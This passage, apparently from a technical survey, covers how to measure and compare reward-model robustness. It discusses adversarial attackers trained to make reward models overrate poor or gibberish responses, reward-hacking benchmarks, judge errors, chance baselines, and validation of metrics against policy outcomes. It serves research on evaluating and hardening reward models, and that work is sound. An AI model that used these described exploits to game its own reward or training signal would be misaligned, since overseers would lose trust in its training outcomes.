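The adversarial success rate counts only overrated responses, because those are the ones a policy can exploit. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) measures the opposite failure, underrated responses. It edits the preferred response in each pair and reports the percentage drop in how often that response wins.

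### What a reported rate depends on

Two published rates are comparable only if the tests agree on several choices:

- **Comparison response.** "High" usually means higher than another response to the same prompt. A strong model's reference answer is harder to beat than an ordinary response from the starting policy.
- **Thresholds.** Some tests require only a reversed ranking, others a large gap.
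- **Judge.** People, language models or a second reward model may supply the gold signal.
- **Attempts per prompt.** A test may count every attempt separately or count the prompt if any attempt succeeds.
- **Selection rule.** The attacker may submit the attempt with the highest proxy score, or choose by some other signal.
- **Access.** Some attackers see only scores, while others use the reward model's gradients.
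- **Compute.** This covers both the attacker's training and the number of responses it scores.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses different success criteria for different attacks. An attack that edits the characters or words of a rejected response succeeds if the result outscores the preferred response. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a preferred response counts as a success if the score rises at all. A reward model whose score moved up or down at random would fail this second test half the time.

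Tamber and colleagues run their search for edits for up to 512 steps and score 256 candidates at each step, so they can score up to 131,072 texts for one response. They found that smaller search budgets can make a reward model look more robust than it is.

### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) train a language model to attack a reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, rewards the attacker when the target model scores its response above the starting policy's average but a second reward model scores it very low. They use the second model in place of the gold signal during the search, then use the gold signal to judge whether the attack succeeded.

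Disagreement between two reward models is useful for predicting a response's gold score only when it is large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary responses and −0.70 among the attacker's responses. The method also tends to miss responses that both reward models overrate, because the attacker has little incentive to write them.

In a synthetic test, a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as gold and labelled the training data for two smaller proxies, which differed only in the order of their training data. The standard success criterion requires an attack response $y_1$ and a comparison response $y_2$ that the two scorers rank in opposite orders:

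$$r(x, y_1) > r(x, y_2) \quad \text{and} \quad r^*(x, y_1) < r^*(x, y_2),$$

where $r$ is the proxy score and $r^*$ the gold score. Two similar responses can meet this criterion by chance, so Bukharin and colleagues added a strict one:

$$z_{\text{proxy}}(y_1) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad z_{\text{gold}}(y_1) < -1.96.$$

Each $z$ is the distance from the starting policy's average score, in standard deviations. The paper describes the second condition as the bottom 5% of responses, but in a normal distribution only 2.5% fall more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average, and 5% is the share in both tails combined.

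| Source of the attack responses | Standard success | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary overoptimization | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Synonym substitution | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |

These results are for 128 test prompts. For ordinary overoptimization, the team trained a policy against the proxy for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. Synonym substitution came second on the standard criterion but never produced a response that the gold model scored far below average.

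The sources had different budgets. The trained attacker wrote four responses per prompt and submitted the one on which the two reward models disagreed most, while synonym substitution had at least 50 attempts per prompt but no training. Selection also mattered, since strict success on the training prompts fell from 93% to 73% without it.

### How the judge changes the rate

The team then attacked three public reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They had no gold model for these, so they used the standard criterion with three kinds of judge. The table gives the trained attacker's success rates.

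| Target reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The choice of judge changes which reward model looks safest. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model is much harder to attack than the other two according to Llama 405B's verdicts, but about as easy to attack as the 340-billion-parameter model according to the human verdicts.

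Bukharin and colleagues suggest that attack responses may fool the model judges too. The attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model put nonsense in the middle of long responses, where a judge could overlook it. The judges also read each pair in both orders, and an inconsistent verdict counted as a failed attack.

The human figures come from only 50 samples per method. Even when all 50 attacks succeed, the true rate could be as low as 94% at 95% confidence, although the paper gives a standard error of zero.

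*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses jailbreaks as an example to show how judge errors distort a success rate. An imperfect checker distorts the measured share of right answers in the same way.

If the human rate of 83% is correct, Llama 405B recognized at most $0.24/0.83$, or 29%, of the successful attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. A judge can also bias a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each system succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

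A small set of expert verdicts for each reward model and each attack method would give estimates of $t$, the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly, and $f$, the share of failures that it labels as successes. If the measured success rate is $m$, the corrected rate is $(m - f)/(t - f)$.

### Checking that the label still holds

Attacks that edit existing text can also produce false successes. If synonym substitution accidentally makes a rejected response better than the chosen one, the reward model is right to prefer it. Many tests rely on the original label still being correct after the edit.

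*DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this assumption matters. It tested decision models, which choose an option, judge a statement or give a score instead of writing text. Two outside language models answered each edited task without seeing the correct answer, and an attack counted only if both still gave that answer.

The team built the edits against one model, Jev, and applied them to five others. The check lowered the success rate from 69.7% to 36.6% on Jev and from 48.8% to 12.5% on AutoTrust. It also changed the models' ranking. Bosun had the lowest success rate of the six without the check, at 38.9%, but the second-highest with it, at 22.5%.

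The ranking of attack methods by success rate also changed. On robot arm tasks, before the check, synonym substitution succeeded against Jev on 80.8% of samples and character edits on 48.7%. After the check, these rates fell to 3.8% and 33.3%, respectively.

These decision models are not reward models, so the size of the drop may be different for reward models. The check can be too strict, because it discards a genuine attack if the edit fools either of the checking models. The checked rate may therefore be too low, while the unchecked rate is likely too high, so reporting both gives a reasonable range.

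### How often chance succeeds

Even without an attacker, an imperfect reward model will overrate some random responses. Suppose it ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. It then misranks 25%. In half of those pairs the overrated response is the one submitted as the attack, and in the other half it is the comparison. A random response therefore succeeds under the standard criterion 12.5% of the time. If one success in four independent tries is enough, the rate is

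$$1 - (1 - 0.125)^4 = 41\%.$$

For a reward model with accuracy $a$ and $K$ tries, the chance rate is $1 - \big(\tfrac{1+a}{2}\big)^K$.

| Accuracy on random pairs | 1 try | 4 tries | 16 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 59% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 41% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 5% | 19% | 56% | 92% |

If an attack gets only a few tries and counts as successful when it reverses the reward model's ranking of a pair, its success rate partly measures accuracy again. Almost any reward model appears vulnerable when the attack gets many tries.

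The formula assumes independent tries. If the tries share a comparison response that varies from prompt to prompt, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the probability of at least one success is lower. The chance rate is higher if the attacker can see the proxy scores of two random responses and submit the higher-scoring one. Every misranked pair then counts as a success, so a single pair succeeds 25% of the time when accuracy is 75%.

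Chance matters far less under the strict criterion. Take the earlier model in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise. At 75% accuracy, the gold scores and the noise have equal spread, so a response with gold $z$-score $g$ has an above-average proxy score with probability $\Phi(g)$. The chance of meeting both conditions is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{-1.96} \Phi(g)\,\varphi(g)\,dg = \frac{\Phi(-1.96)^2}{2} \approx 0.0003,$$

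where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. That is about 1 in 3,200, and even 50 tries would succeed only 1.6% of the time. Chance cannot explain the trained attacker's 100%.

Unequal numbers of tries can make a weak attack look strong. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from selecting among 392 responses per prompt, and the second from a single response per prompt. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

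The average success rate of a single try does not determine the success rate over many tries. An average of 20% could mean that attacks always work on a fifth of prompts and never on the rest, in which case 50 tries per prompt still succeed on only 20% of prompts. It could also mean that each try has a 20% chance of working on any prompt, in which case 50 tries succeed on almost every prompt.

### Meaningless text that outscores good answers

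Attacks on reward models can use unreadable text. In April 2026, in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues trained attackers whose output was turned into nonsense by a fixed token substitution. The attackers received only scores from the target model. The team tried two kinds of substitution against two Skywork reward models, including the one ranked first on RewardBench 2. An attack succeeded if the nonsense outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

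| Text scored | Llama-based model: average score | Success | Qwen-based model: average score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
| Trained attacker, first substitution | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Trained attacker, second substitution | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

The results with random tokens show that these reward models do not simply overrate unfamiliar text. The substitution was also not enough by itself, since the second attacker succeeded against the Llama-based model only 1.1% of the time before training. The learned patterns also worked on prompts outside the training set.

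The success criterion includes no gold judgement. This matters little here, because repeated fragments of code and of several languages cannot be a good answer to an ordinary question, but it would matter for attacks that produce readable text.

The rates count individual responses, with eight for each of 100 prompts. In the last row, 743 of 800 responses beat GPT-5's answer on the Qwen-based model, with at least one success on 94 prompts. All eight responses failed on the other six prompts, which account for 48 of the 57 failures. If the attempts were independent, nearly all 100 prompts would have had at least one success.

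Response length also affected the result. When Zhang and colleagues cut the first attacker's responses to 1,792 tokens or fewer, their average score on the Llama-based model was lower than that of GPT-5's answers. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average rose from about 7 to over 30. A test with a shorter limit would have missed most of these attacks, though an attacker trained under that limit might have found others.

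### A fixed set of hacked responses

Researchers can also collect exploits once and test every reward model on them. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark of this kind, RewardHackBench. It contains 1,203 pairs of a good response and a "hacked" one with a specific flaw, in 13 subcategories. The flaws include invented authority, missing reasoning steps, excessive agreement with the user and answers to a slightly different question.

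For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision. The hacked responses average 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so a preference for length explains little of the results. The other 419 pairs come from the hard chat section of the original RewardBench.

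Eight open reward models preferred the good response in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, so the hacked response won or tied in 16% to 32%. The latter range is the attack success rate with one attempt per prompt and no search against the model under test.

GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.2% overall, but in the 70 pairs where the hacked response had dropped necessary caveats, it chose the good response only 15 times. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored lower overall than two models with 3 billion and 8 billion.

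Every reward model faces the same attacks, so the results are easy to compare, but developers can fix the flaws these attacks expose without removing others. Liu and colleagues changed only the final scoring layer of each reward model, using a small number of example pairs, and raised the results on its weakest subcategories by an average of 21 percentage points. They did not train a policy against the changed models, so the gain may not hold under a new search for flaws.

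### Making rates comparable

A first step is to subtract the chance rate, which is the starting policy's success rate in the same test. The starting policy gets as many attempts per prompt as the attacker, with the same selection rule and judge. If the attacker succeeds on 60% of prompts and the starting policy on 41%, the attack adds 19 percentage points, or 32% of the 59 points it could have added.

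Lan and colleagues used two baselines of this kind. One repeated each unchanged request eight times, and the other tried four ordinary paraphrases. Repetition alone produced errors on up to 10% of samples in one group of tasks. In every group, the combined attacks had a higher error rate than repetition when measured before the label check, and a higher rate than paraphrasing when measured after it.

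Comparing attack success rates also requires a fixed query limit. In the same study, the most successful text attack made an average of 5,756 queries per sample, while a simpler one made 115. The higher success rate may be due as much to the extra queries as to a better method.

Plotting success against budget shows more than the final rate. Two reward models may both end at 100% even if one takes ten times as many queries to defeat, but the budget needed to reach 50% success would distinguish them. The budget should include the attacker's training. In the study by Bukharin and colleagues, training an attacker took 192 GPU-hours, the same as training an ordinary policy. A trained attacker may find flaws that an ordinary run misses, but it does not reduce the compute needed for the test.

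Evaluations should report severity separately from success rate, because a success rate counts small and large failures equally. Suppose attacks on one reward model succeed on 80% of prompts and lower gold reward by 0.2 standard deviations, while attacks on another succeed on 20% of prompts and lower it by 3 standard deviations. The average drop per prompt is 0.16 standard deviations for the first model and 0.6 for the second, so attacks on the second model do more damage overall.

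For the meaningless text, the size of each model's failure can be measured by dividing the attacker's lead over GPT-5's answers by the gap between those answers and random tokens. With the second substitution, this ratio is 1.26 for the Llama-based model and 0.42 for the Qwen-based one, a threefold difference, although the success rates are 100% and 93%.

### Whether an ordinary policy would find the same responses

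An attacker may find responses that no ordinary policy would write. The synthetic test gives this objection some support. Ordinary overoptimization met the strict criterion only 1.3% of the time, and Bukharin and colleagues note that the overoptimized policy often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Unlike an ordinary policy, their attacker was also rewarded for responses that a second reward model scored low.

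The objection is stronger for meaningless text. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a 2,048-token string an average probability of one in ten, a high estimate for nonsense. A policy that always wrote this string would have a KL divergence of about 4,700 nats from the starting policy. Ordinary PPO runs stay far below that. The attackers did not face this limit because the token substitution turned their ordinary text into nonsense, and their training had no KL penalty.

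Results from reward models trained to resist attacks suggest the opposite. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attack responses to the training data as rejected examples, retrained the reward model, and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. The hardened reward model scored only slightly higher on RewardBench than one trained normally (84.0 versus 83.3), but a policy trained against it stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as one trained against the normal model. This improvement is evidence that ordinary policies sometimes exploit flaws like those the attacker found. Tamber and colleagues also report less reward hacking after adversarial training.

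Part of the benefit may come from teaching the reward model to give low scores to unusual text in general. Adding randomly chosen responses from other prompts also worked well, though not as well as adding the attacks. In the synthetic test, hardening raised the policy's best gold reward only slightly and mainly prevented the later decline. It is also unclear whether success rates would correctly rank a larger group of reward models.

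A developer can make the test more relevant by starting the attacker from the policy to be trained and limiting it to the KL divergence planned for training. Perplexity, which *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* uses to measure readability, gives a rough check on other attacks. It is the inverse of the average token probability, so the string in the example has a perplexity of 10. If the attack responses have a far higher perplexity under the starting policy than its own responses do, training is unlikely to produce them directly.

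A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, as the failed token search in *Reward Under Attack* showed. Unrestricted attacks also still matter when a reward model filters data or moderates content from outside sources, because the people who submit the text are under no KL penalty.

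## Testing whether a metric predicts policy outcomes

A robustness score, such as an adversarial success rate, helps a developer choose a reward model only if it predicts how good the trained policy will be. A metric's predictive validity is how well it forecasts policy outcomes for reward models that weren't used to design the metric. Testing this requires training many policies, and the result can mislead if the reward models are few or closely related, or if the policies are trained under different conditions.

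### The steps of a validation study

1. Choose reward models that differ as real candidates do, in base model, training data, developer and quality.
2. Set some of them aside before designing the metric.
3. Fix the starting policy, the training prompts, the optimizer and the stopping rule.
4. Calculate the metric for every reward model and record the predictions before training.
5. Optimize the policy against each reward model with several random seeds.
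6. Measure the policies with a signal that played no part in the metric.
7. Compare predictions with outcomes on the reward models set aside, without refitting anything.

Step 6 matters because a shared bias can make a metric and an outcome agree. If the same language model labels the test pairs and grades the policies, any reward model that shares its biases will do better on both the metric and the outcome. Shang and colleagues used one gold reward model for both purposes in their main experiment. They saw similar trends when they repeated it with a different gold model and with a GPT judge grading the policies.

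Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, carried out steps 4 and 7 unusually strictly. They studied what happens when developers edit a reward model partway through training. Before any new training, they sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from the current policy and scored them with the old and new reward models. For any measurable quantity $f$, such as the number of headings in a response, theory predicts that its average will change by about

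$$\kappa\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big],$$

where $\Delta r$ is the change in a response's score, the covariance is taken over responses to the same prompt, and $\kappa$ is a constant that depends on the training. Headings should become more common if the edit raises the scores of responses with many headings more than those of other responses.

The team fixed its forecasts, its main analysis and its rule for excluding failed runs before starting 54 training runs. On artificial edits, the forecast explained 82% of the changes in formatting and length after 200 steps. The team then applied the same constant to three real upgrades of the reward model, where the forecast explained 66%. The 66% figure is the better guide to how well the method would work on a new edit.

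### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), a 2024 benchmark by Frick, Li and colleagues, is the best-known test against human judgement. One part contains 16,038 pairs of responses with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each prompt. The team calculated seven metrics on the votes, across seven categories of prompt, and five on the checked answers, across five subjects, for a total of 12 metrics in 12 domains.

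To find out which metrics predict policy quality, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO) once for each of nine reward models. The policy generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each training pair used the reward model's top-ranked response as the preferred one and a response from a randomly chosen rank as the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models, so the pairs differed only because the reward models ranked the responses differently.

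The team then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, along with three unmodified language models. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model had written which answer. The team used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the votes into an Arena Score for each policy.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes | Correlation with human ranking of 20 language models | Arena Score of policy |
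|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

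The starting policy scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons against it.

Pairwise accuracy on the human votes predicted the Arena Score best, with a headline Pearson correlation of 0.77. Among the metrics based on checked answers, the best were accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reward model's scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones. The metrics in the table's third column, which measure how closely a reward model's ranking of whole language models matches people's, had correlations near zero because training uses individual responses. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as voters did but was the least accurate of the nine reward models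 on individual pairs. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena Score.

Frick and colleagues also scored each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They put the accuracies in six categories on a common scale and took a low quantile, which raised the correlation to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

### What the PPE experiment leaves open

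DPO applies little optimization pressure here, because the reward model never scores the responses that the policy learns to write during training. A flaw too rare to appear among 16 responses has almost no effect, whereas PPO might find and reinforce it. DPO also uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model whose scores are too close together for PPO to learn from would do as well as one with the same ranking and a wider spread. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the paper on PPE, acknowledges that metrics from best-of-$n$ curves may matter more with algorithms that overoptimize more easily.

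The small number of reward models, nine, also limits the conclusion. The correlation between overall accuracy in the table and the Arena Score is 0.71, but it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Most of the evidence that accuracy predicts the Arena Score therefore comes from these two related models. Some of the people who built PPE also built the Athene models, though this does not make the votes less valid.

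The metric also had an advantage over RewardBench because 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of Arena conversations as the metric's test pairs, and the final votes came from the same website. This overlap suits a developer whose users resemble Arena's, but the correlation may be lower for other users. A shared preference for long answers seems to explain little of the correlation, which falls only from 0.71 to 0.66 with Arena Scores that adjust for length and formatting. Length was a concern because a rule that always picks the longer response is 59.8% accurate on the PPE pairs, better than three of the nine reward models.

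### How many reward models are enough

The unit of analysis in a validation study is the reward model, so PPE's 12,190 votes produced only nine data points. Sampling error in the Arena Scores, with 95% intervals of about 10 points either way, accounts for less than a tenth of the variation among the nine scores, so more votes would hardly have helped. The main uncertainty is whether a tenth reward model would follow the same pattern.

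Fisher's method gives an approximate interval for a correlation $r$ measured on $n$ independent reward models. It converts $r$ to $z = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converts the results back.

| Reward models | 95% interval if $r = 0.6$ | 95% interval if $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.35 to 0.77 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
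| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

For the PPE correlation of 0.71, the interval is 0.08 to 0.93. Intervals for Spearman correlations are slightly wider.

Extra training runs with new random seeds reduce a different error. If two runs against the same reward model produce different policies, the outcome is noisy and the measured correlation is too low. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and seeds cause as much variation as the reward models do. With 30 runs, a developer could test 30 reward models once each or ten reward models three times each. Testing 30 models would give a correlation of about 0.49, with an interval of 0.16 to 0.73. Testing ten would give about 0.61, but with an interval of −0.04 to 0.89. Adding reward models is therefore usually better, with only enough repeated runs to estimate the noise. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) used repeated runs this way. It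 predicted the policy that training on a new reward would produce, and compared the prediction error with the difference between two training runs on that reward.

With so few points, one reward model can decide the result. A useful check is to recalculate the correlation with one model left out at a time and, separately, to resample the training seeds, as *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) does for correlations across language models. In one of that paper's three environments, the correlation with model size fell as low as 0.12 when one model was left out, because a single 13-billion-parameter model had produced much of the trend.

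### When the data points are not independent

Fisher's formula assumes independent data points, which is not true when an experiment uses each reward model as both gold and proxy. The 90 proxy–gold pairs of Wen and colleagues come from only ten reward models, so one unusual model affects 18 pairs. For a correlation of 0.6, treating the pairs as independent would give a confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.72, while ten independent points would give −0.05 to 0.89. The real uncertainty is probably somewhere between. One can estimate it by repeatedly drawing whole reward models at random, with replacement, and recalculating the correlation from the pairs among those drawn.

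Reward models from one family often share a base model or training data, so they are likely to make some of the same errors. If a study has $n$ reward models in families of $k$, and members of a family have correlations of $\rho_m$ in the metric and $\rho_o$ in the outcome, the effective number is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_m \rho_o}.$$

Twelve reward models in four families of three, with both correlations at 0.8, provide about as much information as five independent ones. The similarity within families also affects step 2. If a metric's designers have seen one member of a family, testing the metric on another member is weak evidence, so they should hold out whole families. Lai and colleagues tested their metric on a group that included reward models they had trained with a matching method, so their high correlation doesn't show how the metric would do on unrelated models.

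Pooling several tasks can also inflate a correlation, because an easy task raises all of its scores. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate a robot's surroundings, compared success rates under two reward designs and found a Pearson correlation of 0.92 over 18 points pooled across tasks. The paper warns that these points mix differences between tasks with differences within them and include the same baselines more than once. Its main comparison uses seven models and excludes those baselines.

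### Leaderboard leaders and the best of many metrics

A correlation depends on how widely the reward models vary. If a metric has a correlation of $r$ over all reward models, and a selected group has only $u$ times the usual standard deviation on that metric, the expected correlation within the group is

$$r_u = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}.$$

If a metric has a correlation of 0.8 overall, its correlation falls to 0.55 in a group with half the usual spread and to 0.32 in a group with a quarter of it. The metric's predictions are just as precise in absolute terms, but the differences it has to detect are smaller.

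Frick and colleagues chose popular reward models that scored well on RewardBench, so RewardBench had little chance of telling them apart. Its negative correlation shows that it could not rank nine of the leading reward models of 2024, but is weak evidence about whether it could identify a poor one. Adding deliberately bad reward models creates the opposite problem, because almost any metric can detect them. A study should report the correlation both for the full range of reward models and for those a developer would realistically choose from.

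Trying many metrics also produces high correlations by chance. PPE has 74 combinations, from seven metrics in each of seven categories and five metrics in each of five subjects. If 74 independent metrics were unrelated to policy quality, the best of them would typically reach a correlation of about 0.75 over nine reward models. The PPE metrics overlap heavily, so the real effect is smaller, but even with ten independent metrics the best would typically reach 0.54. This is only a mild concern for pairwise accuracy, which most researchers would have chosen in advance. It is more serious for the low-quantile score, because the team tried many quantiles and reported where the correlation peaked.

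Small differences between metrics are even harder to establish. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogues, had a Spearman correlation of 0.700 with the best-of-$n$ outcome, compared with 0.633 for RewardBench 2. The paper calls its own benchmark the more reliable predictor, partly because only its correlation is significant at the 5% level ($p \approx 0.036$ against 0.067). These p-values correspond to nine reward models, and with so few, swapping two neighbours in the outcome ranking can change a Spearman correlation by as much as the difference between the benchmarks.

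A proper comparison of two metrics resamples the reward models and each time calculates the difference between the metrics' correlations with the policy outcome. It needs a large sample. If the true correlations with the outcome are 0.8 and 0.7, and the metrics correlate at 0.8 with each other, a study needs about 120 independent reward models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Ranking reward models and choosing one

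A developer who wants to train one policy only needs to identify the best reward model, and a metric that ranks reward models well overall can still get this wrong. For example, a metric that ranks ten reward models correctly except for swapping the best and fifth-best has a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the correct ranking, but a developer who relies on it will train on the fifth-best. Another metric that puts the best model first and orders the other nine at random has an average correlation of only 0.27, but it always identifies the best one.

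The choice of statistic can change whether a benchmark appears to predict policy outcomes. The benchmark from Ma and colleagues had Spearman correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 with the two policy outcomes, but it scored 0.92 and 0.93 on normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more weight to the top of the ranking. NDCG is high because the most accurate of the six reward models also gave the best policy, which is a single observation. Random orders also score high on NDCG, averaging 0.80 for six reward models with values from 5 down to 0.

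Shang and colleagues report a measure that is easier to interpret, the loss from following the metric's top choice. This loss depends on one reward model, so it also needs an interval. Resampling the reward models shows how often the metric's top choice would have been poor.

### What else could explain the result

Malik and colleagues found that reward models from a different base model lineage than the policy did badly in PPO despite high benchmark scores. If most high-scoring reward models in a study share the policy's lineage, a metric may look predictive only because its scores correlate with shared lineage. Repeating the test with a starting policy from another lineage can reveal this.

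If the metric's test prompts also appear in training or in the final evaluation, its correlation with policy outcomes partly reflects performance on those particular prompts. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with 20 widely used evaluations and made sure none overlapped. Prompts of the same type can still be used if the developer will train on that type.

**Score scale.** The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\tau$ depends on the reward model's scores $r$ only through $r/\tau$. Multiplying all scores by 10 therefore has the same effect on that policy as dividing $\tau$ by 10, but it doesn't change accuracy or best-of-$n$ results. In simple policy gradient training without a penalty, the same scaling makes each update ten times as large, as a higher learning rate would, although optimizers such as Adam cancel much of this. A study that uses the same settings for every reward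 model may be comparing effective penalty strengths as much as reward models.

Reward models score responses on different scales, and the usual remedy is to divide each model's scores by their standard deviation on the starting policy's responses. But this also removes differences in reward variance, which Razin and colleagues found to affect the speed of training. Rescaling is therefore appropriate for testing how good a reward model's judgements are, but raw scores are needed to test what happens if a developer uses the model unchanged.

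No single rescaling can help if a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response to a prompt. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges used to train policies on science questions. An 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed test set, but its scores were nearly constant within each of eight groups of four responses saved at step 800. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge's scores varied more within the groups, and training with that judge produced the best policy in the comparison.

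**Unequal KL divergence.** After the same number of steps, one policy may have moved much further from its starting point than another. Wang and colleagues also predicted how reward model edits would change the gap between proxy and gold reward. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings of the edits had a Spearman correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking of the artificial edits had reversed, and exploratory analyses linked the reversal to how much further the policies had moved. A metric validated on short runs can therefore fail on long ones. Reporting outcomes at equal KL divergence as well as at equal steps shows whether differences in KL divergence explain the ranking.

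Researchers often choose the learning rate and KL penalty by experimenting with one reward model, then use the same settings for all the others, which gives the first model an unfair advantage. To avoid this, they can either tune on a reward model outside the study or run the same small search for every reward model, with the same rule for choosing the final checkpoint.

### Flipped labels and natural differences

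Reward models that differ only in their share of flipped labels, like those of Wen and colleagues, have the same base model, architecture and training recipe. This removes most of the confounders above while still letting the models vary widely in quality. But random flips create few of the systematic errors that real reward models make, and a policy can learn to exploit systematic errors more easily than scattered ones.

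Reward models that differ naturally have realistic errors, but they differ in many ways at once. If a large reward model with new training data outperforms a small one with old data, the comparison can't show whether the metric detected the difference in size or in training data.

The evidence suggests that results from one kind of reward model may not carry over to another. Wen and colleagues found a lower correlation between accuracy and best-of-$n$ outcomes when the reward models differed in the amount of training data than when they differed in the share of flipped labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, real upgrades kept their order at step 200, but artificial edits that changed how the reward model valued headings and lists did not. Here, the artificial models made long-run prediction look harder than it was for the real ones.

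Reward models trained on flipped labels are best used to check the experimental set-up, because a metric that cannot rank them is unlikely to do better on real ones. Evidence that a metric helps developers choose between reward models should come from models that differ naturally. A single correlation across both kinds would mostly measure how well the metric separates heavily damaged models from the rest.

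### A protocol for a small and a large budget

According to Wang and colleagues, a single training run costs hundreds of GPU-hours, so most teams can afford only a small study. With about 20 runs, a reasonable plan is:

1. Choose 12 public reward models that the metric's designers did not use, with no more than two from any family.
2. Name one metric to test and two simple baselines, such as pairwise accuracy and best-of-16 gold reward, and record all three sets of predictions.
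3. Tune the optimizer on a reward model outside the study, and rescale all scores on the starting policy's responses.
4. Train one policy against each reward model, then train two more with new seeds for four of them, which makes 20 runs.
5. Measure each policy at the planned KL divergence and at the end of training, with checked answers or judges that played no part in the metric. Have people grade a few hundred of the responses as a check on the judges.
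6. Publish every reward model's metric and outcome, the correlation with its interval, the range when each reward model is left out, and the loss from following the metric's top choice.

A correlation of 0.8 in this study would have a confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.94, and one below about 0.58 would not differ significantly from zero. This precision is enough to reject some poor metrics but not to choose between two good ones.

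With about 200 runs, a team can also design a metric and test how far it generalizes:

1. Collect 60 naturally differing reward models. Use 20 to design the metric, and hold out the other 40, keeping each family on one side of the split.
2. Train one policy against each of the 20 design models, then fix the metric's formula and any fitted constants.
3. Train two starting policies from different lineages against each of the 40 held-out models, with two seeds each. This takes 160 runs.
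4. Use the remaining 20 runs to repeat ten of the held-out models with half and with double the KL penalty.
5. Run best-of-$n$ with all 60, which needs no further training.
6. Calculate the correlation separately for each policy and optimizer, and resample whole families to get the intervals.

A correlation of 0.8 across 40 independent reward models would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.89. The interval would be wider if many of the models were related. If the metric predicts the outcome for one starting policy but not for the other, developers should repeat the small study on their own policy before relying on the metric.
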